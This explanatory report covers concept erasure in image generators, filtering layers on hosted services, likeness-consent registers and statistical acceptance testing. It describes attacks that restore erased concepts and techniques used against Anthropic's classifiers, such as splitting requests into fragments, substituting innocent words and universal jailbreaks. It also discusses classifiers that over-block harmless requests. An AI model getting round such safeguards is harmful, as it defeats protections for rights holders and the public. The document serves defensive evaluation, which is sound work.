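*Unlearn in Context* applied the noise test to models from which the researchers had erased ten celebrities. A vision-language judge scored resemblance from 0 to 100, so the scores are not success rates. Training with varied phrases reduced the score from 39.6 to 14.9 for AP and from 28 to about 12 for ESD, but only from 33 to 30 for a method called AGE. In one example, after AP had erased Margot Robbie, ordinary prompts no longer produced her, but under the noise attack her features still visibly formed in the intermediate pictures. Training with varied phrases largely prevented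 this.

UCE scored lowest in the noise test, at 2 without the addition and 1.1 with it. This may be partly because it had become worse at drawing people in general. In the ordinary test, its pictures of celebrities it was meant to keep scored only 31 for resemblance, compared with 77 for the best of the five methods.

### Reaching inside the model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the erased model's internal activations directly. Their test, SAE-Audit, requires both the original and the erased model. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Each feature tends to respond to particular content.

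The audit starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. For each feature, the researchers measured how strongly and consistently the original model's response differed between the two prompts (A), and what fraction of that difference remained after the erasure (R). They then ranked the features by

V = A · (1 − R)

A feature with A = 2 scores 1.8 if only a tenth of its response to cats remains, and 0.2 if nine tenths remains. The researchers took the top ten features at each of three places in the network and combined the original model's values for them into a fixed direction, d. As the erased model generated a picture, they added this direction to its activations, h, at every step:

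h′ = h + α · d

The strength, α, was chosen on one set of scenes and tested on another. The prompt and the weights stayed the same. For comparison, a direction built from randomly selected features was also added.

The study covered thirteen concepts and six erasure methods. The table gives the percentage of test pictures in which a detector found the erased concept after the intervention. A dash means too few pictures qualified for the test, which could happen when the erasure had already failed with ordinary prompts.

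| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 81 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 81 |
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 | 74 | 77 | – |
| Stormtrooper | 78 | 50 | 35 | – | 31 | – |
| Spider-Man | 24 | 4 | 55 | – | 3 | 33 |
| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 25 |

The random direction brought these concepts back in at most 6 per cent of pictures, except for bicycles with SDErasure, where the figure was 44 per cent. Cats and bicycles usually came back, and Pikachu seldom did. Spider-Man came back in more than half the pictures after UCE but hardly at all after MACE. Objects and nudity met the study's criterion for recovery in 26 of 28 pairings of concept and method, while styles, characters and logos met it in 14 of 39. The study included no celebrities. Its closest case to the Disney licence is the stormtrooper, a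 masked Star Wars character, which came back in about a third to three quarters of the pictures.

These figures are probably too high, because the table reports the better result from two versions of each audit, and some runs reused scenes whose results the researchers had already seen. When they fixed the settings in advance and made new pictures after erasing "cat" with UCE, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 (15 per cent), compared with 76 per cent in the table. It found none in the pictures made with the random direction. Detectors can also mistake a texture for the object, and some pictures contained cat fur without a cat. In a small check of the same case, human raters accepted 10 of 20 pictures as showing both the cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the random direction.

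Pikachu's low figures show only that this kind of direction didn't bring him back. The model may still be able to draw him after erasure. For art styles, a direction that used all the activations recovered an average of 37 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the audit's own direction, which used only a few features.

### Holding the weights

Someone with the weights doesn't need these techniques, because they can train the model further. Shi and colleagues cite work by Liu and Zhang in which light fine-tuning restored erased behaviour, much as further training revives suppressed knowledge in text models. Erased concepts can also return by accident when someone fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose, according to research cited in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Deng and colleagues could also identify which concepts a provider had erased by comparing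 the released weights with those of the public original.

If the original model is public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, anyone who wants the erased content can simply download the original. Erasure can therefore delay a determined user only if the provider has never released the unedited weights.

### What robustness costs

Yin and colleagues call a model "trivially robust" when it resists attacks because it can no longer produce coherent pictures. They demonstrated this by switching off the part of S-GRACE's training that preserves other concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk then never succeeded, but the model's pictures were incoherent and its Fréchet inception distance worsened from 15 to 87.

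Less extreme versions of this trade-off appear throughout the field. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 11 per cent of the time against a method called SalUn, close to its 8.5 per cent against AEGIS. But SalUn's Fréchet inception distance was 33.6, about twice the original model's 16.7, while AEGIS's was 17.4. STEREO was among the hardest methods to attack in the noise tests, but the model could then draw only about half of the other concepts recognisably.

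The damage is usually worst for things that resemble the erased concept. Wei and colleagues found that after MACE had erased an object, the model still drew 91.6 per cent of randomly chosen objects correctly but only 79.4 per cent of similar ones. Models had trouble drawing motorbikes after bicycles were erased. For celebrities, the result depended on the method. After erasure with ESD, the detector recognised celebrities similar to the erased one in 68.6 per cent of pictures, down from 82.2 per cent for the original model. MACE caused no such drop. A studio that licenses an illustrated Han Solo would want this test run on him, since his is the permitted face most like the excluded one.

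Defences can also interfere with each other. Lee and colleagues combined a text encoder from which they had erased nudity with an image network from which SPEED had erased 50 celebrities. The erased celebrities remained rare, at 3.6 per cent, but recognition of the celebrities the model was supposed to keep fell from 88.5 to 79.3 per cent.

Erasing one thing can change how the model draws people in general. Wei and colleagues compared pictures of "a person" with pictures of "a man" and "a woman", before and after erasure. The original model's pictures of "a person" were already slightly closer to those of "a man", with a score of 0.005, where zero means no difference. After erasure with ESD, the score rose for every kind of erased content, reaching 0.014 for objects. The other methods gave mixed results.

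The paper also states that ESD consistently increased ethnic bias. Its table doesn't support this, since "a person" moved closer to pictures of Black people after ESD in all five categories. The differences are all small, but they are still a reason to check the demographic balance of an erased model, because a test that counts only faces or logos would miss the change.

More robust erasure doesn't always mean lower quality, however. In one test in *Unlearn in Context*, a model drew only 46 per cent of the objects it was meant to keep after AdvUnlearn was used to erase five others. Training with varied phrases raised that to 73 per cent, and the erasure stayed almost as complete. In the noise tests, erased concepts also came back far less often with HiRM than with UCE, and HiRM preserved more of the other concepts. A provider therefore can't excuse a badly damaged model by saying that robust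 erasure always does this much damage.

### How much of this a hosted user can do

Developers of erasure methods can reasonably reply that many of these attacks require access that ordinary users don't have. Lee and colleagues say HiRM is intended for deployments that a provider or platform controls. Users of such a service can't read the model's activations, add noise midway through generation or submit their own embeddings. Attack success rates measured with full access therefore tend to overstate what these users can achieve.

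SAE-Audit provides the best support for this reply. It adds a direction taken from the original model, and in one control test that direction could produce the concept even when the prompt asked for something else. The audit may therefore be putting information about cats back into the erased model instead of uncovering what was left there. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that how much information remains after erasure is unresolved. Anyone who can run the audit also already has a model that draws cats, so they have no practical reason to attack the erased one.

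The reply doesn't cover attacks that need only text. Any user can type a description, which still produced the erased object in 26 to 38 per cent of pictures from models edited with ESD, UCE or MACE. Users can also copy ready-made adversarial prompts, which worked on ESD more than half the time. These prompts may work less well on a commercial model with a different text encoder. But Ring-A-Bell's list succeeded 88 per cent of the time on the unedited FLUX model, which has a newer image network and a second text encoder alongside the older type.

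Many hosted services also accept pictures. A user could make a rough image with an open-weight model and ask the service to improve it. This resembles the test in which an erased model finishes an image the original model started, where UCE, ESD-x and RECE all did badly. An uploaded picture gives the user less control than an unfinished image inside the model, so users might recover erased content less often on a real service, but none of these papers measured this.

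For an actor's face on a hosted service, the most relevant figures are EMMA's: named and described celebrities appeared in at most about 3 per cent of pictures after ESD, UCE or MACE. Those figures come from an old model and from users who weren't trying very hard. Tailored prompts succeeded 41 per cent of the time against MACE, which is a better guide to what could happen if the weights leaked, though that test was on nudity.

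The reply also fails if the contract promises removal, because what remains in the model matters even if no user can reach it. Several popular erasure methods failed the noise tests, which are the most useful evidence in that case because they add no information about the erased concept.

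## Filtering prompts and outputs on a hosted service

After MACE erased 100 celebrities from an image model, about one in 23 pictures generated from their names still showed a recognisable face. A provider that hosts the model can add filters to catch some of those pictures, because every request and result passes through its computers.

### One request, layer by layer

A video service working under a clause like Disney's can use a list of banned names to block the prompt "Harrison Ford as Han Solo, realistic" before using any compute to generate a video. The list also blocks requests for the silent film star who was also named Harrison Ford. If the user leaves out both names and asks for a cocky young smuggler captain in a black waistcoat, the prompt no longer matches the list.

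Users can also get around refusals on commercial services. In *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?*, Cheng (2026) reports that most AI tools, including Google's Gemini and Midjourney, refuse explicit requests for the Mandalorian, a Star Wars character. A carefully tailored prompt can still produce a close likeness, and Cheng made one with Gemini.

The next layer is a language model that reads the whole request and judges what the user wants. It can recognise a description, a nickname or a misspelled name, and take earlier messages into account. But many men could play a cocky young captain, and at this stage no face has been generated to check. Refusing every such request would also block the other space pilots that the specification for Han Solo was meant to keep available.

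The service can rewrite the request instead of refusing it. It might change the smuggler captain to "an illustrated space pilot with an invented face" and send that to the generator. The provider may also have erased Ford from the generator, or the service may add his name as a negative prompt.

After the model generates a video, an output classifier can inspect it. This check doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request, so it can catch a face that the prompt checks missed. A general classifier detects broad categories, such as photorealistic people or violence. A face matcher then compares each face with the reference photographs, using the agreed threshold, and a voice matcher does the same for the soundtrack. These checks are weakest on small, blurred or half-turned faces and on drawn caricatures. They also run only after the provider has paid to generate a video that it may have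 to withhold.

The last layer is the user's account. The service can count how often it blocks each user and suspend those who keep trying. This deters repeated attempts, but it doesn't stop a user who succeeds the first time.

An uploaded picture bypasses most of the early layers. If the user uploads a film still and types "make him walk along a beach", the text contains nothing to block, and rewriting it won't remove Ford from the picture. The provider therefore has to run the face matcher on uploads. It still has to check the results too, because a rough sketch or a heavily altered photograph may pass the first check and become recognisable only after the model has improved it. Restricting uploads of photorealistic people, as OpenAI did when it launched Sora 2, solves much of this problem but also stops people from using their own family photographs.

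### Rewriting the request

The best measurements of prompt rewriting date from 2024. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (Chiba-Okabe and Su, 2024) starts from a defence that He and colleagues had tested. A language model rewrites the prompt to remove references to a protected character, and the image model also receives a negative prompt containing the character's name and five words that often accompany it.

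Their own method, PREGen, adds a selection step. GPT-4 writes 20 variations of the rewritten prompt, and the image model makes a picture from each. The program delivers the most typical of the 20 pictures and throws the rest away. To find it, the program calculates each picture's average distance from the others:

score(i) = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ (1 − s_ij)

Here n is the number of pictures, s_ij is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of pictures i and j, and the sum runs over all the other pictures. The picture with the lowest score is chosen.

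Suppose a request for "a mustachioed character" produces three pictures. Two show ordinary men, at a distance of 0.2 from each other, and the third shows Mario, at 0.6 from both. The ordinary men each score 0.4 and Mario scores 0.6, so the program delivers an ordinary man. If two of the three pictures show Mario instead, the Marios score 0.4 and the program delivers Mario. Chiba-Okabe and Su warn of this failure and found that the phrase "Italian plumber" seemed to be strongly associated with Mario. PREGen uses many different wordings partly to avoid depending on one such phrase. The same failure could occur with a real person's face, for example if most of the space smugglers a model draws look like Harrison Ford.

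The table shows the percentage of 50 well-known characters that appeared in the results, averaged over three runs. The descriptions were about 50 words long and didn't name the character.

| Image model and request | No defence | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5, name | 78.6 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| PixArt-α, name | 56.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| SDXL, name | 82.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
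| Playground v2.5, description | 26.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| PixArt-α, description | 27.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| SDXL, description | 26.6 | 1.4 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from the older defence. PREGen at least halved the remaining failures when users typed a name, but it had to generate 20 pictures for each one it delivered. With 10, it still did about as well as the older defence or better. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from only 150 attempts, and a true failure rate of 1 per cent could easily produce none.

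The delivered pictures still showed the general subject the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse, but may have strayed further from the details of the request. Chiba-Okabe and Su also warn that choosing the most typical picture could reinforce demographic stereotypes. On a licensed service, this kind of rewriting also removes permitted characters along with excluded ones, so a user who asked for the illustrated Han Solo would get an anonymous space pilot.

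These experiments tested characters, not actors' faces, and did not include attempts to get around the defence. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues still list standardised evaluation and robustness against adaptive attacks as open challenges for the field. A provider that relies on rewriting should measure its effectiveness again on its own model.

### Filters that people were paid to break

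The best-tested filters of this general kind protect text models. Researchers at Anthropic built them to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is prohibited, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and what is permitted, such as explaining high-school chemistry.

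A language model uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, which the researchers then have translated, paraphrased and recast in the style of known attacks. They train two smaller language models on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as Claude writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered 405 people up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would make Claude answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people took part and spent more than 3,000 hours over two months. None of them found a universal jailbreak, although they did extract some harmful information. One apparent success resulted from a deployment error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

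The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more practical version. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 per cent.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its filters in a demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who took part spent about 3,700 hours on it. The filters held for five days, but on the last two days four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told people at once whether they had succeeded, and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the demonstration, both of which made it easier to beat than a real service.

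Later attackers exploited the separation between the two classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking fragments, or by having Claude answer with innocent words in place of dangerous ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore trained a classifier to read the answer together with the request. It worked better but needed 50 per cent more computation, so they first screened conversations with a less demanding classifier and passed on only the suspicious ones.

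In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations Claude has already calculated:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it uses activations Claude has already computed. It passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

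The table compares four systems. An approach counts as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Share of real traffic refused (%) | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 | 150 |
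| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The added computing fell sharply, to roughly 1 per cent for the fourth and final system, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The ranking by robustness is less certain. Testers breached the fourth system once in 198,000 attempts, but at the third system's breach rate only one or two breaches would be expected, so the result doesn't show that the fourth is better. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert testers outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of work. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the fourth without finding one.

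Anthropic has since used similar classifiers for computer security. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to identify software flaws despite the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocked this technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable 5's classifiers already had a wide "safety margin" and deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless.

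Anthropic later reduced such errors in biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in computer security because the model was more capable, yet the safeguards produced fewer false blocks than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

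### From weapons to faces

None of these tests involved pictures, but several of the methods should carry over. A provider could write a constitution for the Han Solo clause that lists illustrated versions, other space pilots and ordinary men of Ford's build as permitted, and generate training pictures for each. The biology update suggests that spelling out permitted cases can prevent many false blocks. A classifier could also look at the prompt and the picture together, because a face that only somewhat resembles Ford is stronger evidence of a violation if the user asked for a smuggler captain from a 1970s film.

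Probes may be useful too. GLoCE, the erasure method whose gate opens when an unfinished picture starts to resemble an erased person, already does something similar inside an image model. Diverting requests could work even better for pictures than for text. When a classifier gives an uncertain result for a face, the service could deliver an illustrated version with a generic face, which would annoy a wrongly flagged user less than a refusal.

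To succeed, Anthropic's testers had to get detailed answers to a whole set of questions, because building a weapon takes many steps. But a single video showing Ford's face breaches an exclusion clause. "No universal jailbreak" is therefore the wrong standard for a likeness, and the 4.4 per cent success rate on individual prompts is a closer comparison.

Disguising material to get past a filter makes it less useful to the attacker, in both text and images. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks of the kind that had beaten the early classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. An actor's face is also useless to the user if nobody can recognise it, which limits how far the user can distort it to evade the matcher. However, someone might obtain a distorted version and repair it with other software.

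Image services have an advantage over chatbots because they can finish every check on a picture or short video before showing the user any of it. A chatbot shows its answer while it is still writing, so its classifier has to judge unfinished text.

A filter for faces, however, is likely to block permitted requests by mistake more often. Most people who talk to Claude never ask about anything close to nerve gas, which helps explain how the final system could refuse only 0.05 per cent of traffic. On a service that licenses the illustrated Han Solo, many customers will ask for something very close to the excluded picture.

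### Why most blocks can be mistakes

False alarms can outnumber real violations in a test, and on a live service they cost innocent users their pictures. Suppose a service generates 10 million pictures a day and 1,000 of the requests seek an excluded face. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. It blocks 990 of the 1,000 and misses 10. It also blocks 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,000 pictures, which is about 10,000. The share of its blocks that are correct is

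990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9 per cent

The filter therefore blocks about ten innocent users for every one who was looking for the excluded face. If the false-block rate were 0.05 per cent, the same as the final Anthropic system's total refusal rate, about 17 per cent of blocks would be correct. The provider would have to reduce the false-block rate to about 0.01 per cent for half of the blocks to be correct.

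Whether this matters depends on what the provider does after a block. Losing one picture in a thousand is a small nuisance to most users, who can try again. Suspending an account after a single block would be much worse, because most of the suspended users would have done nothing wrong. Staff could review the blocks before suspending anyone. At one minute each, 11,000 blocks a day would take 183 hours to review, or about 23 people working eight-hour shifts.

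Waiting for several blocks before suspending someone helps if the filter's mistakes are random, but they often won't be. A man who resembles Harrison Ford may trigger the face matcher every time he uploads a photograph of himself, and after three blocks he will look like a persistent offender.

The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how many people try to generate the face. If a new film raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 100,000 a day, about 91 per cent of the same classifier's blocks would be correct, but it would miss 1,000 excluded pictures a day instead of 10. A provider that reported only the share of correct blocks would therefore appear to be protecting the rights holder better, even though more excluded pictures were getting through.

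### Why miss rates don't multiply

It is tempting to think that two layers that each miss 10 per cent of excluded requests will together miss only 1 per cent. That is true only if their failures are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

and the last factor is usually larger than the second layer's ordinary miss rate.

Suppose one excluded request in ten is hard to catch, perhaps because it leads to a small, half-turned face in an unusual style. Each layer misses 80 per cent of the hard requests and 2 per cent of the easy ones, or about 10 per cent overall. Even if the two layers miss hard requests independently of each other, both miss 64 per cent of them. Together they miss 6.4 per cent of all excluded requests, more than six times the 1 per cent expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. With a third layer of the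 same kind, about 5 per cent would still get through.

Filtering layers share weaknesses. Two face matchers trained on similar photographs may both be poor at recognizing profiles. A prompt checker and a picture checker from the same family of models may both fail to recognize a minor performer. A vague description is more likely to pass the prompt check, and also more likely to produce a face that only roughly resembles the actor, which is the kind of face the matcher judges least reliably. Determined users make this worse by keeping the prompts that get past one layer and then working on getting past the next.

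Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The scores of two separate language-model classifiers matched each other more closely than the small classifier's scores matched the probe's. Combining the two classifiers gave only a modest improvement. Combining the small one with the probe worked much better, although the probe needs far less computation than another classifier. They conclude that the probe detects signals that the separate classifiers miss.

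A provider should therefore choose layers that rely on different evidence. A voice matcher can catch a video in which Ford's face is too small to identify, and a record of the user's uploads can show where a face came from when the output matcher gives an uncertain result. The provider must test the whole service to learn how often all the layers fail together, since even good classifiers can fail through an error like the one that released 128 extra tokens.

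### The filter needs the face

Most of these layers need information about what they are supposed to keep out. PREGen puts the character's name in the negative prompt, and Chiba-Okabe and Su assume an "oracle" that supplies the right name for every request. They cite evidence from He and colleagues that a language model can usually supply the names of famous characters. It may not be able to name an actor who has had a few minor roles.

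A negative prompt also works only if the generator associates the name with the face. If the provider has already erased "Harrison Ford" from the model, using his name as a negative prompt may no longer steer the picture away from his face, so two defences that each work alone can interfere with each other.

A face matcher doesn't depend on what the generator has learned, but it needs pictures of the performers whose faces it is meant to block. Performers who don't want an AI company to have their pictures must therefore hand some over or let the company collect them. The company could delete the photographs and keep only the embeddings computed from them. But embeddings from one network generally can't be compared with those from another, so the company would need the photographs again whenever it replaced the matcher.

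### Sora 2, Muse and who has to ask

A service that can recognise a face still needs a rule about whose faces to block. OpenAI dropped Sora 2's opt-out rule for copyrighted characters three days after launch, according to Vermillio's *Why Celebrities, Content Creators, Musicians, Actors, and Athletes Need to Pay Attention*. Vermillio sells likeness protection, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

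After the Bryan Cranston case, OpenAI also strengthened its guardrails on voice and likeness, but Axios doesn't report which layers it changed or how often they failed afterwards. When the Disney deal was announced, OpenAI and Disney assured the union that they would meet their obligations to performers and keep building systems for responsible use. Depicting public figures in Sora required their prior consent, given through the "characters" feature.

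Meta took the opposite approach on July 7, 2026, when it launched Muse Image, an image generator that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), Meta didn't notify the people who appeared, and they had to opt out if they objected. Meta replied to critics that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people, but those protections didn't require the person's consent.

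The next day, the talent agency CAA asked Meta to make "protection the default on Muse Image, not the exception", according to TheWrap's *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*. It wanted people to opt in before anyone could use their likeness. It also wanted artists to be able to set restrictions on their likeness, monitor its use and prevent unauthorised endorsements, which requires records as well as filters. SAG-AFTRA advised its members to opt out and called for a "clear and conspicuous" opt-in, according to eWeek's *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*. The article also notes that although Meta excluded the accounts of users under 18, an adult's public account may be full of pictures of their children.

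Meta removed the tagging feature on July 10 but kept Muse Image. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey note in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that Muse Image can use photographs as input. Removing tagging makes copying a face less convenient but doesn't prevent it if a user can save someone's picture and upload it.

Opt-in and opt-out registers need different filters, and the same mistake by a face matcher has opposite effects.

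| | Opt-out register | Opt-in register |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on it | People who refuse | People who agree |
| Everyone else | Allowed | Blocked |
| The matcher fails to recognise someone on it | An excluded face gets through | A person who agreed gets blocked |
| The matcher mistakes a stranger for someone on it | A harmless picture gets blocked | Someone who never agreed may get through |
| Who has to act | The person who objects, on every service | The service or user who wants the likeness |

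An opt-in register protects people who have never heard of the service, and most of its missed matches only cause inconvenience. However, the rule is hard to enforce for people who aren't on the register. If a user names, tags or uploads a person, the service can detect that a real person is involved and ask for proof of consent. But when the model produces a photorealistic face from a description, the service can't determine whether the face is invented or belongs to a real person who isn't on any list. Blocking every such face would enforce the rule, but also prevent most photorealistic pictures of people.

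A practical service probably needs both a list of people who have consented and a list of people it must never show. It can check names, tags and uploads against the first list and finished pictures against the second. To be on the second list, a performer still has to supply reference photographs, even if the service calls itself opt-in.

A shared register could at least save performers from repeating this with every company. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) describes one designed by RSL Media, the Human Consent Standard. People mark their identity, works, characters or trademarks as allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. RSL Media planned to open a free public registry in June 2026 and turn these choices into signals that AI services could check before they train on or generate something. The "allowed with terms" setting could in principle express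 a rule like Disney's, with an illustrated Han Solo allowed and Ford's face prohibited. But the signals only record permissions, so each service would still need its own matcher to recognise a face, and each matcher would make errors.

People can also withdraw consent after a picture has been made. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), withdrawing consent from Muse did not remove pictures that others had already made. Checking a register only when a picture is generated will always miss later withdrawals. To find the older pictures when someone withdraws, the provider has to record whose likeness each one uses, and even then it can delete only the copies on its own service.

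## Testing whether a service keeps to the exclusion

A studio can't use the error rates of a hosted service's separate filters to work out how often the whole service will fail, because the filters tend to miss the same requests. It has to test the finished service. In an acceptance test, the customer checks a product against agreed criteria before accepting it. For an exclusion clause, the criteria come from the written specification.

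Testers already do something similar with chatbots. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes a pilot that began in Singapore in February 2025 and paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The test plan for one chatbot combined baseline questions about material it was supposed to know, stress tests with other questions from the same field, and automated attacks. Testers were also to count refusals and check by hand whether they were justified.

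### Choosing the prompts

A test of the Han Solo clause could use four groups of prompts.

| Prompts | Example | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A random sample of customers' real requests | How often Harrison Ford's face appears when nobody is trying to get it |
| Permitted | An illustrated Han Solo, or a space pilot with an invented face | How often the service wrongly refuses |
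| Indirect | A description of the character that names neither him nor Ford | How easily users get the face without naming it |
| Adversarial | Whatever skilled testers can devise in a fixed time, including uploaded pictures | How much effort it takes to get the face |

Few ordinary requests are likely to produce an excluded face, so a purely random sample is an inefficient test. If 1 per cent of requests ask for something like Han Solo, a random sample of 3,000 will contain only about 30 of them. The tester can instead draw 3,000 requests from that 1 per cent, plus a smaller sample from the rest in case the model produces Harrison Ford's face unexpectedly.

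The studio should keep its test prompts secret, because a provider that knew them could add them to a blocklist and pass without improving the service. For the same reason, testers should use ordinary customer accounts. They should also run each prompt several times, since it may produce Ford in one picture and someone else in the next.

Both sides need to agree on the detector, its threshold and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Otherwise each will be tempted to argue for the detector that gives the result it wants.

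### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the service produces an excluded picture in a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts produce none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent or higher, a test of 3,000 attempts would find no failures at most about 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 attempts can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For any test that finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at the same confidence.

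A few failures don't make the test useless, but they raise the limit.

| Failures in 3,000 attempts | Highest rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.57% |

Confirming a very low failure rate takes many tests. If the contract required fewer than one excluded picture in 100,000 requests, the tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. At ten cents a picture, that would cost $30,000 for every version of the service, and video would cost far more.

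The limit also applies only to prompts like those tested. Three thousand clean results from English descriptions do not establish a limit for Korean descriptions or for requests that include a photograph.

Even a test with 3,000 suitable prompts may miss a fault if it covers too few performers. Suppose a licence excludes 1,000 performers and the tester tries 100 prompts on each of 30 of them. If the provider has forgotten to load reference photographs for 2 per cent of the performers, the chance that the tester's 30 include none of them is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 per cent. The test would then probably find no violations, although the face matcher could not recognise 20 of the excluded performers. It would be much better to use the 3,000 prompts to test all 1,000 performers three times each.

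### Checking the detector and the refusals

People have to check some of the detector's results, including pictures it did not flag. Suppose a test produces 10,000 pictures, the detector flags 150 of them, and reviewers confirm that 30 show an excluded face. The confirmed rate is 0.3 per cent, but the detector may have missed faces in the other 9,850 pictures. If reviewers check a random 500 of those and find nothing, the rate among them could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. That would mean about 59 more violations, making the total almost three times the number confirmed. To bring the possible number of missed faces down to ten, reviewers would have to check nearly 3,000 unflagged pictures and again find nothing.

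Testing also needs to measure how often the service refuses permitted requests. If it refuses 12 of 600, the measured rate of false blocks is 2 per cent, and the true rate is probably between about 1 and 3.5 per cent. The pass mark should cover both this rate and the rate at which the service produces excluded pictures.

A test result applies only to the version of the service that was tested. A new model, a different threshold or a feature that accepts more uploads can let excluded faces through, so the tester should rerun the old prompts and add new ones after every update.

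Small tests are bad at detecting that a service has got worse. Suppose a studio makes 3,000 attempts before an update and 3,000 after it, and failures rise from 3 to 9. If both versions had the same failure rate, at least 9 of the 12 failures would fall in the second test about 7 per cent of the time. The studio would have good reason to investigate the rise, but it couldn't be sure that the service had got worse.

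### Users who keep trying

A low failure rate per attempt gives less protection when one person can make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, which a clean run of 3,000 prompts can't quite rule out, the chance is the same after 1,000 attempts. A patient user could make 1,000 attempts in a few days, and a program could make them much faster.

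The provider can limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a user whose account closes after 20 tries has only an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This limit helps as long as opening another account is difficult.

This sum and the confidence limit both assume that every attempt comes from the same pool of prompts, with the same average chance of success. That isn't true of an opponent who adapts. Consider two services that each fail in 0.1 per cent of attempts. In the first, every prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing Ford. In the second, 999 prompts in 1,000 never produce him and the remaining one always does. A test that runs 3,000 different prompts once each would give about the same result for both. But once a user of the second service finds a prompt that works, they can post it online, and the failure rate for anyone who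 uses it will be 100 per cent.

A determined user also learns from failed attempts. Suppose the chance of success is 1 per cent on each of the first 20 attempts, then rises to 5 per cent on each of the next 80 because of what the user learns from the refusals. The chance of at least one success is then about 99 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the user learns nothing. The formula can also overestimate the chance of success, as it does when someone keeps repeating a hopeless prompt, but determined users have every reason to change what they type.

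The confidence limit fails for a similar reason. It describes the average over a sample of prompts, but an opponent looks for the worst prompt, which may be nothing like those in the sample. Testing more prompts of the same kind makes the estimate of the average more precise but does not bound the worst case.

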